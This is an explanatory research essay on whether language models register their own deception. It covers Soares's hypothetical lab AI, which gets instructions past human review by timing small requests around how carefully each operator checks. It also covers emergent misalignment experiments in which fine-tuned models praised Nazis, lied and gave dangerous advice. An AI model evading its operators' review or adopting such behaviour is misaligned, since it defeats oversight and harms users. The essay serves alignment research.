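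## Whether a model that produces falsehoods registers that it is deceiving

Lie probes work only if some internal state accompanies a model's lies. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a capable AI could deceive its operators without having any thought that looks deceptive. He was answering researchers who thought it might be enough to train an AI not to deceive.

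### Deception without a deceptive thought

The argument has four premises:

1. Whether deceiving the operators would help an AI reach its goals is a fact about the world, and it stays true whatever thoughts the AI avoids.
2. A capable AI has general methods for finding and using helpful facts, such as simplifying a problem or restating it in abstract terms.
3. Training against deception teaches the AI to stop thoughts that resemble the deceptive thoughts it had during training.
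4. The general methods can combine in new ways that lead to a deceptive plan without producing any such thought, and developers can't remove the methods because the AI needs them for everything else.

If these are true, an AI may arrive at a deceptive plan that nothing inside it marks as deceptive.

Soares's example is an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory run by people. Training has given it detectors that shut down deceptive thoughts, including any thought about avoiding the operators' review. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because the operators are reading the instructions, but the AI cannot consider that, so it treats the delay as a fault that might block the lab for 200 years. When it tries to study the fault, the detectors keep stopping it as its thoughts get close to review.

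Another part of the AI detects the interruptions and applies a method that has worked on other problems. It represents the situation as an abstract network of points and connections, including the operators and how carefully each one checks. It then searches the network for a route to the goal. The route it finds is to send about a dozen small requests first and wait for a particular weekday. The detectors do not respond, because they have never operated on abstract networks. Extending them to networks might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games.

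The AI in this story tracks the facts that make its plan work, since the network represents how carefully each operator checks. But nothing connects that representation to the detectors for deception, and a probe trained on recognisable lies would probably miss the plan too. If deception requires an intention to mislead, the AI may not be deceiving anyone, although it gets instructions past people who might have stopped them.

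Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, thought the story described an AI that fails to understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares replied that an AI could understand its own reasoning perfectly well and still not care about reporting it. Xu's description fits the moment when the AI finds its plan, but the AI then investigates the interruptions, discovers that it cannot think about some subjects normally, and sets out to fix this. Xu also asked why the AI would use an abstract network instead of something more mundane, and Soares agreed that this was a fair question.

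Soares thinks developers could avoid this problem either by building an AI whose goals would not in fact benefit from deception, or by understanding its thinking well enough to notice when harmless methods start to combine into a deceptive plan. He considers the details of the story unlikely but expects real systems to have some other weakness of the same general kind. He also says that early success in training AIs not to deceive would be little evidence that the training will last, which makes the argument hard to test on current models.

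### Could a system learn the concept early?

In the online discussion of the essay, one critic objected that the AI in the story uses its intelligence only to pursue the laboratory's goal and avoids deception only by reflex. An AI that wanted to be honest could also use its intelligence to stay honest, for instance by looking for ways its plans might mislead people. A defender of the argument replied that penalising deceptive thoughts is likely to produce only reflexes, and that an AI that reflected on those reflexes would probably treat them as obstacles.

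The critic answered that neither goal has a built-in advantage. Suppose an AI maximises

log A + log B

where A is its progress on a technical project and B is its honesty. Because the logarithm falls without limit as A or B approaches zero, the AI will never give up either one completely. This shows that an agent can keep two competing goals, but not that training would produce such an agent.

Another critic suggested that "avoid being deceitful" might be a simple enough goal for a system to learn with careful training early on. The system could then apply it to every plan, however described, including any scheme for getting round the rule. The reply was that such a check would have to improve as fast as the system's planning, which would make it as hard to build as reliably giving an AI any other goal, and that nobody knows how to do that.

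Defenders of the argument also said that the boundary of deception is so irregular that training examples will miss parts of it. A critic pointed out that models have learned to write poetry, which nobody can define precisely either. The defenders answered that a mistake about what counts as a poem is harmless, whereas a capable AI could exploit a gap in its concept of deception.

The critics seem to be right that a system could learn a lot about deception early, because language models are trained on a lot of text about it before anyone trains them to be honest. It is less clear whether they apply that knowledge to their own conduct. Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie probe caught one model's false denials to business customers but missed nearly all of those to free customers. A probe is not the model's own check, but this is the kind of failure Soares describes, in which a change of setting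 removes the warning sign but the behaviour continues.

### What a model learns from false answers

Researchers can study a simpler form of the question by training a model on false answers and seeing what else changes. The model might learn only to give certain false answers to certain questions, or it might learn to be dishonest, in which case it should also become less honest on unrelated tasks.

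If training a model on one kind of dishonest answer makes other kinds more common, that is evidence that the model groups them together. When a single internal state already produces many kinds of dishonest answer, strengthening that state is an easy way for training to make the new answers more probable, and the other kinds become more common too. Without such a shared state, there is no reason to expect other lies to increase. The evidence is indirect, because the training could also strengthen carelessness or sarcasm. Researchers also need a control model trained on true answers to the same questions, since any fine-tuning changes behaviour to some extent.

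In 2026, two researchers ran such a test with the language model Qwen 2.5 32B. They gave it 400 blog posts from a collection that records each author's gender, and told it to reason from the text and commit to "male" or "female". It was wrong 29% of the time. They then built two pairs of matched training sets. The first pair consisted of the model's correct responses and its incorrect ones. The second consisted of the 284 correct responses and a false copy of each, with the same reasoning but the opposite final answer.

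The researchers tested the trained models on 90 questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors. Models trained on false answers deflected these questions and adopted the government's framing about as often as models trained on true answers. All four training sets reduced that framing by about 14 percentage points. Whether the answers were true also made no difference when the researchers used Gemma 3 27B or changed the training method.

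A wrong guess about the gender of a post's author is usually just a mistake, so the researchers looked for false answers that contradicted something the model had registered. They sampled 16 responses to each post and kept the false ones that a judge, told to ignore correctness, found persuasive. For 34 such responses, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning. The probe identified the author's true gender 74% of the time.

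Training on these responses had a slightly larger effect. It was the only training that made the model use more of the government's framing on the censorship questions. But it did not make the model lie more under pressure on MASK, and the researchers did not run all their other tests. They concluded that a conflict between what a model registers and what it says is not enough to teach it general dishonesty.

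This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The 74% is about 25 of 34 responses, which is unlikely to be luck, but the model may not have used the information that the probe read. The style of a blog post is also uncertain evidence of gender, so a model could register some signs that the author is a woman and sincerely conclude that the author is a man. And 34 responses are very few to learn a general disposition from.

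A model may also make false statements because it has become indifferent to the truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares what a model had been told about a fact with what it then claimed, using Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. Training on human ratings lowered V from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that training had confused it about the facts far less than its claims implied. An indifferent model need not register each false claim as deceptive, because the truth has little influence on what it says.

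Probes cannot easily show what a model learned from fine-tuning. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five small models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes distinguished the copies' activations almost perfectly, but probes could also detect fine-tuning itself with an AUROC of 0.99 or more, whatever the training data contained. Zolfaghari's analysis suggests that the trace left by fine-tuning is largely separate from the difference between correct and wrong answers. Even so, the probes did little better than guessing on paraphrased questions, and steering gave no reliable evidence that the models use the direction the probes found.

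### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The effects of other narrow training have spread much further. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled the programming tasks.

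Two controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code for the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Insecure code alone therefore does not produce the effect. The model must have responded to the relation between the request and the reply, which is a much subtler difference than the presence of a false statement.

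This is the best evidence in these experiments that a model classes its training examples as wrong without being told so. However, supplying vulnerable code to a user who asked for it is not deceptive, malicious or a failure to do the job, so the control does not show which of these, if only one, the model is responding to.

A stated purpose does not completely remove the effect. Dubiński and colleagues later trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the version with legitimate requests. It behaved well on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar educational framing. With the same framing, the rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code. In GPT-4o it was only 0.3%.

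Mixing good and bad training examples produced the same pattern. A GPT-4o model trained on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The bad behaviour was still broad, but the model showed it only in settings that resembled the harmful training examples.

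Developers have used the effect of a stated purpose as a training method. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and the models learned less of it. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training were also better at preventing models from learning it. This makes sense if training changes a model's general character only when the instructions do not already account for the answer.

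### Do wrong answers spread in the same way?

Insecure code is harmful, so the spread of misalignment might depend on harm rather than falsehood. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using answers in eight fields, including mathematics and science. For each field, they trained separate copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 answers that were either correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. For example, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

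Reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model. A reward is only a number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that the training draws on something already in the model.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong material, then measured how often it deceived people on the DeceptionBench benchmark. Its deception rate before this training was 26.9%.

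| Training material | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medical advice | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

Every wrong set produced more deception than the correct set in the same subject, although the difference was negligible for subtly wrong mathematics. Severely wrong code only brought the rate back to its original level. The effects were larger on MASK, where wrong mathematics lowered the honesty score from 56.9 to 34.3 on one group of questions but raised it on another.

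These findings contradict the claim that false answers always teach a model only a wrong mapping. MASK was also one of the tests that showed no change in the gender experiment, so the choice of test cannot fully explain the difference in results.

### The directions that training strengthens

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They compared each feature's average activation on the test questions before and after the harmful training and picked the 1,000 most promising features. Then they steered the model along each of these and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

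The strongest feature was one they named "toxic persona". In ordinary text it responds mostly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its increase also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm or satire.

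None of the ten features is described as dishonesty. Steering towards the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering towards sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. A model that gives wrong answers because it has become sarcastic differs from one that is trying to mislead, because sarcasm normally lets the audience see that the speaker does not mean the words.

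Evidence from other models more strongly supports a link with deception. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison in four open models and found stronger features for deception and manipulation as well as sarcasm. Steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

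Researchers often explain such results with personas. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) sets out the idea: an assistant that inserts vulnerabilities into code is probably malicious or sarcastic in general, so training on such code favours a character with those traits. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose training updates the odds of a malicious assistant over a helpful one as a person might update on evidence:

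new odds = old odds × p(answer | malicious) / p(answer | helpful)

If the odds that an assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to write each piece of insecure code, three examples make the odds even. If the user asked for insecure code, both assistants are about equally likely to write it, so the odds hardly move, however many examples there are. Real training adjusts weights and need not follow this rule, but the calculation does explain the result of the main control.

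The persona account is incomplete. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted how far the harm would spread by measuring how similar a test question was to the training prompts in the model's activations before fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

Here h is the activation for the test question and c is the average activation for the training prompts. The farther h is from c, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tends to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. The correlation would be weaker for single answers, because the researchers averaged groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from the best layer. When they made a model harmful with a prompt instead of training, distance made no difference to how harmful its answers were, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than switch on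 an evil character.

Li and colleagues also rewrote training sets in a different format while keeping the content. They turned bad medical advice into programming functions, for example, and insecure code into advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

Earlier researchers reported that models trained on different harmful data converge on one direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found this convergence only among similar datasets. In the model Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. If a single state for wrongdoing underlay all these cases, the directions should have been more similar.

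*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving the answers it gives when playing other characters. If the assistant still turned harmful, that would mean a model can shift towards a bad character without losing that ability.

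Honesty seems to keep its own direction even after fine-tuning makes a model misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector taken from the original model raised its honesty to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method. The same steering reduced its misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Honesty and general good behaviour are therefore linked in this model but distinct. The experiment shows that the misaligned model can still use a direction for honesty, but not whether that direction registers anything when the model lies without steering.

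### Why the gender experiment found so little transfer

Model size is the easiest explanation to rule out. The gender experiment used models with 32 and 27 billion parameters, and researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models of that size and in much smaller ones.

The paper on the gender experiment suggests that general deception may require agency, such as a stable role, private information and repeated success at concealing it. That may be true of a consistent deceiver that plans ahead and hides the evidence. But broad misbehaviour cannot require such agency, because models learned it from single replies to programming requests, in which they had nothing to conceal over time.

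Framing affects the results of the insecure-code experiments, and the researchers varied it in the gender experiment too. They told the model either that it was an expert at profiling writers or that it was a deceiver who knew the truth and had to mislead people. The change had no consistent effect. But this is a poor test of whether deceptive framing causes transfer, because an instruction to deceive makes deception the requested behaviour, much as a teacher's request does for insecure code. Inoculation prompting suggests that such an instruction would weaken transfer, if it had any effect.

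Differences in the data probably explain much of this. The insecure-code set had 6,000 examples, while the gender sets had a few hundred at most. The gender responses all ended in one of two words, and the prompts were probably far from questions about censorship or requests to lie to a customer. If so, little would transfer on Li and colleagues' account. Any dishonesty might also have appeared only on prompts that resembled the training task, as it did with the fish recipes, but the researchers tested unrelated prompts.

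The gender responses were also mostly the model's own words and included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both factors by training models on 6,000 trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers, using a prompt that requested such answers. When they repeated that prompt after training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% after training on answers that included the reasoning, and 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same answers.

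The persona calculation suggests why a model would learn so little from its own mistakes. Qwen wrote its wrong guesses while trying to answer correctly, so a sincere assistant was already fairly likely to produce them, which makes them weak evidence of a dishonest character. A sincere assistant would be much less likely to give 6,000 wrong answers to questions it could easily get right. This contrast favours the view that transfer depends on whether the model classes the behaviour as wrong, but the experiments also differ in the amount and format of their data.

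The reversed answers are harder to explain this way, because a sincere assistant would seldom argue for "female" and then answer "male". The model may have learned a wrong mapping in the strict sense, a simple rule of stating the opposite of its conclusion. That rule fits those examples without any change of character.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train one copy of a model on false answers to questions it reliably answers correctly, and another copy on false answers to questions where it can only guess. The number, source and format of the answers would be the same for both. Both copies would learn falsehoods, but only the first would learn to contradict answers it could already give correctly. If only the first copy became less honest on unrelated tasks, the model would be distinguishing lies from mistakes during training, even though nothing in the data named the difference.

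## Giving a model a new word for a behaviour

If a model tracks a distinction that has no name, researchers can try to supply one. They add a new word, or neologism, to the model's vocabulary and train its meaning on examples. They can then use the word in ordinary requests or ask the model what it means.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. Each has some that the other lacks, and Hewitt and colleagues expect close study to reveal differences even in those that both seem to have. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move in a game of Go it won against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised experts, and the program may have relied on a general pattern that no human player had noticed. Another example is AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts, which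 grandmasters seem to have partly learned.

A new word can also guard against wishful interpretation. OpenAI found a neuron whose activity roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A researcher who gives the neuron's concept a new name is more likely to look for cases where it differs from what people mean by sentiment. Words also combine with each other, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

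One objection is that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are hard to use. Nobody could talk easily about houses if they had to describe one every time. This is a good reason to want new words, but it weakens the "can't" in their title, because people could still understand a machine's concept from a long description.

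### Do models and people converge on the same concepts?

New words would matter less if models came to divide the world as people do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The main reason it gives is that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer ways of representing the world will work for all of them.

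To compare two networks, A and B, they gave both the same items and found each item's nearest neighbours in the activations:

alignment = average over items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of k items whose activations in network A are closest to those for item i. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models when the researchers compared pictures with their captions. Colours provide a link to human perception, because statistics on which colours appear together in images, like the statistics of text, roughly match the space of colours that people see.

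But the alignment between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With ten neighbours per item, two networks at that level share fewer than two of them on average. This is still more than chance, since unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbours if there were a thousand items.

Some of the other evidence for convergence was a measurement artefact. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling the items in one network and measuring the score that unrelated items get. After the correction, convergence in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

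It is also unclear what the networks are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on the endpoint. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Comparing models with people is important for the question of names. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes using representations from LLaMA3-70B to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were less accurate than the estimated ceiling of about 68%, which was based on how often people agreed with one another. The model's concepts therefore overlap considerably but incompletely with human ones, and some distinctions could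 well exist only in the model or only in people.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, but superhuman performance alone does not imply this. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person without having a concept that people lack.

### How a model learns a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open chat model from Google. A language model turns each item in its vocabulary into a list of numbers called an embedding, which its first layer receives as input. The researchers froze all the model's existing weights and added one vocabulary item with its own embedding. They took the new embedding's starting values from an unrelated word, either "accurate" or "single".

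They then took 700 varied questions and had a stronger model write answers that showed a certain behaviour, such as flattering the user. After each question they added a request like "Give me a ~flattery answer", where "~flattery" is the new word. The model receives only the word's embedding, so the spelling is just for the researchers' convenience. Training adjusted only this embedding, until the request made flattering answers more probable. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it works exactly as before on any prompt without the new word.

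Each training example pairs an answer that shows the behaviour, y⁺, with one that does not, y⁻. Let r(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer y. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, who repeated the method on another model, use a loss equivalent to

L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(βr(y⁺))

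where σ is the same function as in logistic regression, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. The first term falls as training favours y⁺ over y⁻. On its own, it would allow both answers to become less probable, as long as y⁻ fell further. The second term prevents this by rewarding a rise in the probability of y⁺ itself. Before training, r is zero for both answers and the loss is about 1.39. With β at 0.2, raising the log-probability of y⁺ by 10 and lowering that of y⁻ by 10 reduces the loss to about 0.15.

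### How well the words control behaviour

Hewitt and colleagues measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards that of the training answers:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

A judge model rated Gemma's usual answers 1.6 out of 10 for flattery and the training answers 8.5. The new word closed 103% of that gap, making Gemma's answers slightly more flattering than the training answers. Across seven behaviours, tested on 100 new questions, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average. Only the word for long answers did poorly, at 36%.

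The researchers also tried putting ten examples of a behaviour in the prompt instead of training a word. This closed 46% of the gap on the five behaviours they tested, while the trained words closed about 100%. The comparison is uneven because each word was trained on 2,100 examples. Gemma's small size also matters, since the same ten examples closed 86% of the gap for the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro.

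A new word may offer no better control where English already has suitable ones. Park and colleagues trained new words in the model Mistral 7B for short answers and for answers suited to children. These closed 95.5% and 69.2% of the gap, while plain English instructions closed 94.8% and 85.7%.

New words can be combined, but the results vary. When Hewitt and colleagues used two new words in one request, such as the words for flattery and for a single sentence, the words closed 52% of the gap on average. Training each word in more varied requests raised this to 76%. In Mistral, adding the word for short answers to the word for child-friendly answers reduced the child-friendly word's effect from 69% to 23%.

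A model is better at combining a new word with other operations when the word's training examples include such combinations. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) trained new words for operations on strings of digits, such as shifting every digit one place to the right. Each word consisted of 20 embeddings. When the training examples used the shift only by itself, the model was 46% accurate at combining it with an operation missing from those examples. When the examples used it with up to two other operations, accuracy rose to 72%. Two words trained separately also worked together, and did much better than examples in the prompt.

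Negation also tests whether the embedding behaves like a word. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, the new words closed 75% of the gap on average when the researchers varied the wording, and 24% when they put "not" before the word. The words had been trained only in positive requests, so Gemma must have applied what it had already learned about negation.

### Asking the model what the word means

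Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma to explain its new words, a method they call self-verbalisation. None of the training examples contained a definition. To get an answer, they often wrote the start of Gemma's reply, for instance "Ok, ~wrong responses are characterized by". In one such reply, about the word for wrong answers, Gemma continued with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and compared these responses to "a digital shrug".

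A fluent explanation might be unrelated to what the word does. The researchers therefore devised a plug-in test: they replaced the new word in a request with the model's explanation of it and checked whether the behaviour still appeared. They tested single synonyms and longer descriptions that Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote from Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word. The table gives the percentage of the gap closed.

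| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A description can score high without being accurate. The long description for wrong answers is an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, misspell words or avoid the question. It closed 127% of the gap because nonsense also counts as a wrong answer, but the researchers had trained the word on answers with factual errors and similar flaws.

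The questions also included the request itself, such as "Give me a ~flattery answer", so Gemma's replies could show the behaviour as well as describe it. When asked for synonyms of the flattery word, Gemma added a compliment to each one. Gemini could have inferred the instruction from the compliments alone. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

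The synonyms often reflect the word that supplied the starting values. The embedding for wrong answers started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro". The embedding for frequent use of "like" also started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone".

The same thing happened in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, where Africa and Holmes (2026) taught larger models a new word for reckless advice about extreme sports. The word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "thing". OLMo explained the word as "entity" or "object", much as it explained an untrained copy of "thing". Qwen most often answered "imbalance", but sometimes "risky" or "careless". The most common answers from a larger Gemma model were "understand" and "lied". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an account of the original research,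 acknowledges that nobody has worked out when self-verbalisation succeeds.

### The case of "lack"

The idea for the plug-in test came from an answer that looked like a failure. Hewitt and colleagues had trained a new word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma made up an etymology, saying the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list of synonyms included "no", "absence" and "lack".

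The researchers tested one of these words, "lack," anyway. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemma's recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems unrelated to a human reader but has a similar effect on models.

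The choice of word matters, because not every odd request shortens the answers. Among Gemma's other synonyms, asking for a "text" answer reduced the average to 17.7 sentences, almost as much as "lack" did, but asking for a "record" answer left it at 42.8. It is less certain that "lack" is a machine-only synonym, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out. The researchers relied on their own sense of what people would find odd.

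"Lack" also affects Gemini, so it probably doesn't work only because of a quirk in Gemma. However, both models come from Google, and similar training may have given them similar associations. If the word had the same effect on models from other developers but not on people, that would be a small example of models converging with one another but not with people.

### A label or a new control

A trained embedding might label a distinction the model already tracks. It would then resemble McDowell's "that shade", except that the embedding remains usable when the sample is gone. Or it might be a new input that produces the behaviour without connecting to any distinction the model uses elsewhere.

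The frozen weights suggest that a new word acts as a label for something the model can already do. In Mistral, training the word sets only 4,096 numbers in a network with about 7 billion weights, so the word has to draw on the network's existing abilities. Berthon and colleagues cite earlier research showing that trained embeddings can teach a model a task only if its weights already contain the necessary mechanisms. They also tested existing words on several models. Including the word "XOR", which names an operation that outputs 1 when two binary digits differ, in a prompt improved accuracy more than describing the operation did. Including "XNOR", the name of the opposite operation and a much rarer word in text, did not help.

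A model can produce a behaviour on request without recognising it. Training can settle on any embedding that leads to the right answers, even one unlike the embedding of an ordinary word. Hewitt and colleagues found that some of the embeddings they trained grew unusually large, and in some later versions they added a penalty to limit their size.

Africa and Holmes tested whether two small Qwen models could recognise the trait a new word stood for. They showed the models answers with and without the trait, and asked whether an answer contained what the word stood for, or which of two answers contained more of it. The models failed 11 of 12 tests when the words had been trained only through requests like "Give me a ~concept answer". Such a word may control a behaviour well, but the model cannot reliably use it as a name for that behaviour.

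The researchers then trained new words in three larger models, using both requests for the trait and questions about it. The models recognised and compared examples with 93% to 100% accuracy for every trait except toxic replies in online debates. Because their weights were frozen, the models must already have contained most of what was needed to tell the answers apart.

Yet these words had little effect on behaviour. The researchers put the sports and finance words by themselves in the system prompt, which holds a chat model's standing instructions. In Qwen, this raised the probability of reckless answers relative to careful ones about two- to fivefold, and in Gemma it had no effect. An English instruction to give dangerous advice raised the relative probability at least fiftyfold. The words might have had more effect inside a request, but the results suggest that naming a behaviour and controlling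 it are partly separate abilities.

Researchers could test whether a particular new word uses a distinction the model already had by training a probe for the behaviour before adding the word. If the word moves the activations along the probe's direction, and stops working when researchers erase that direction, it probably uses the existing distinction. If it works just as well after the erasure, training may have made the word work in some other way.

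### A concept with no ordinary name

English already has words for flattery, brevity and refusal, so success with these behaviours does not show that a new word can capture a distinction that has no name. Hewitt and colleagues therefore tried a harder concept: answers to which a stronger model assigns higher probability. An answer qualified if its average log-probability under Gemini was at least 0.03 higher than that of a reference answer to the same question. This definition can be written in English, but it is little use as an instruction because it does not describe what such answers are like.

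They trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers with more numbers. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers were more likely than the reference answers, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The results for the other words complicate what looks like strong evidence that Gemma learned a concept with no ordinary name.

| New words in the request | Likelier under Gemini | Short | More numbers |
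|---|---|---|---|
| likely | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| short | 72% | 74% | 33% |
| numerical | 10% | 5% | 97% |
| numerical, likely | 24% | 4% | 77% |
| short, numerical | 55% | 40% | 89% |
| short, numerical, likely | 67% | 39% | 47% |

The word for "short" produced likelier answers slightly more often than the word for "likely" did, so Gemma may have learned "likely" largely as another word for "short". But brevity doesn't explain the whole effect, because adding "likely" to a request for numbers raised the share of likelier answers from 10% to 24% without making short answers more common.

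Avoiding numbers might explain some of the rest. Adding "likely" to "numerical" reduced the share of answers with more numbers from 97% to 77%, and adding it to "short" and "numerical" reduced that share from 89% to 47%. Gemma may have learned a mixture of familiar features that tend to make text more probable under Gemini. In that case the new word names a useful combination of features, and Gemma need not have had a single unnamed concept before training.

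Researchers can also build a word from distinctions the model makes itself. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had a Gemma model write several answers to each question and rate them out of 5. They trained a word on the contrast between its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" what the word stood for, Gemma rated them 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for the opposite kind of tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned of hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. The ordinary word "good" might have had the same effect, but the researchers did not test it.

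Researchers could apply the same method to honesty by training a word on pairs of a model's own honest and dishonest answers about facts. The training could include questions that ask the model to recognise examples. They could then test whether the model applies the word to flattering lies or to false denials of a hidden goal. If the model used the word for false statements about geography but not for those denials, its category would be narrower than the one English speakers call "dishonest".

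## Behaviour that models follow but cannot describe

When researchers taught Gemma a new word using only examples of its use, the model could often explain the word. *Tell Me About Yourself*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, found that models can sometimes also describe behaviour they learned from examples, with no new word involved.

### Models that can name what they learned

In their simplest experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions that each had a safe option and a risky one. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, which repeats the experiment on the open model Gemma 3 12B, gives the number of questions as 288 and quotes one in which the model has to post one of two memes. The first will certainly get 100 likes, and the second will get either 1,000 or none. The model answers with a single letter. The risky option is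 sometimes A and sometimes B, and no label marks it as risky.

After this training, researchers ask the model to describe itself, for instance by rating its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. A model trained on the risky answers describes itself as risk-seeking, and one trained on the safe answers describes itself as cautious. The training data contained no self-descriptions, so the model cannot have copied one.

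In the reproduction, the fine-tuned Gemma models answered about 97% of new questions with the kind of option they had learned to prefer. Their answers to ten questions about their own attitude to risk shifted in the same direction.

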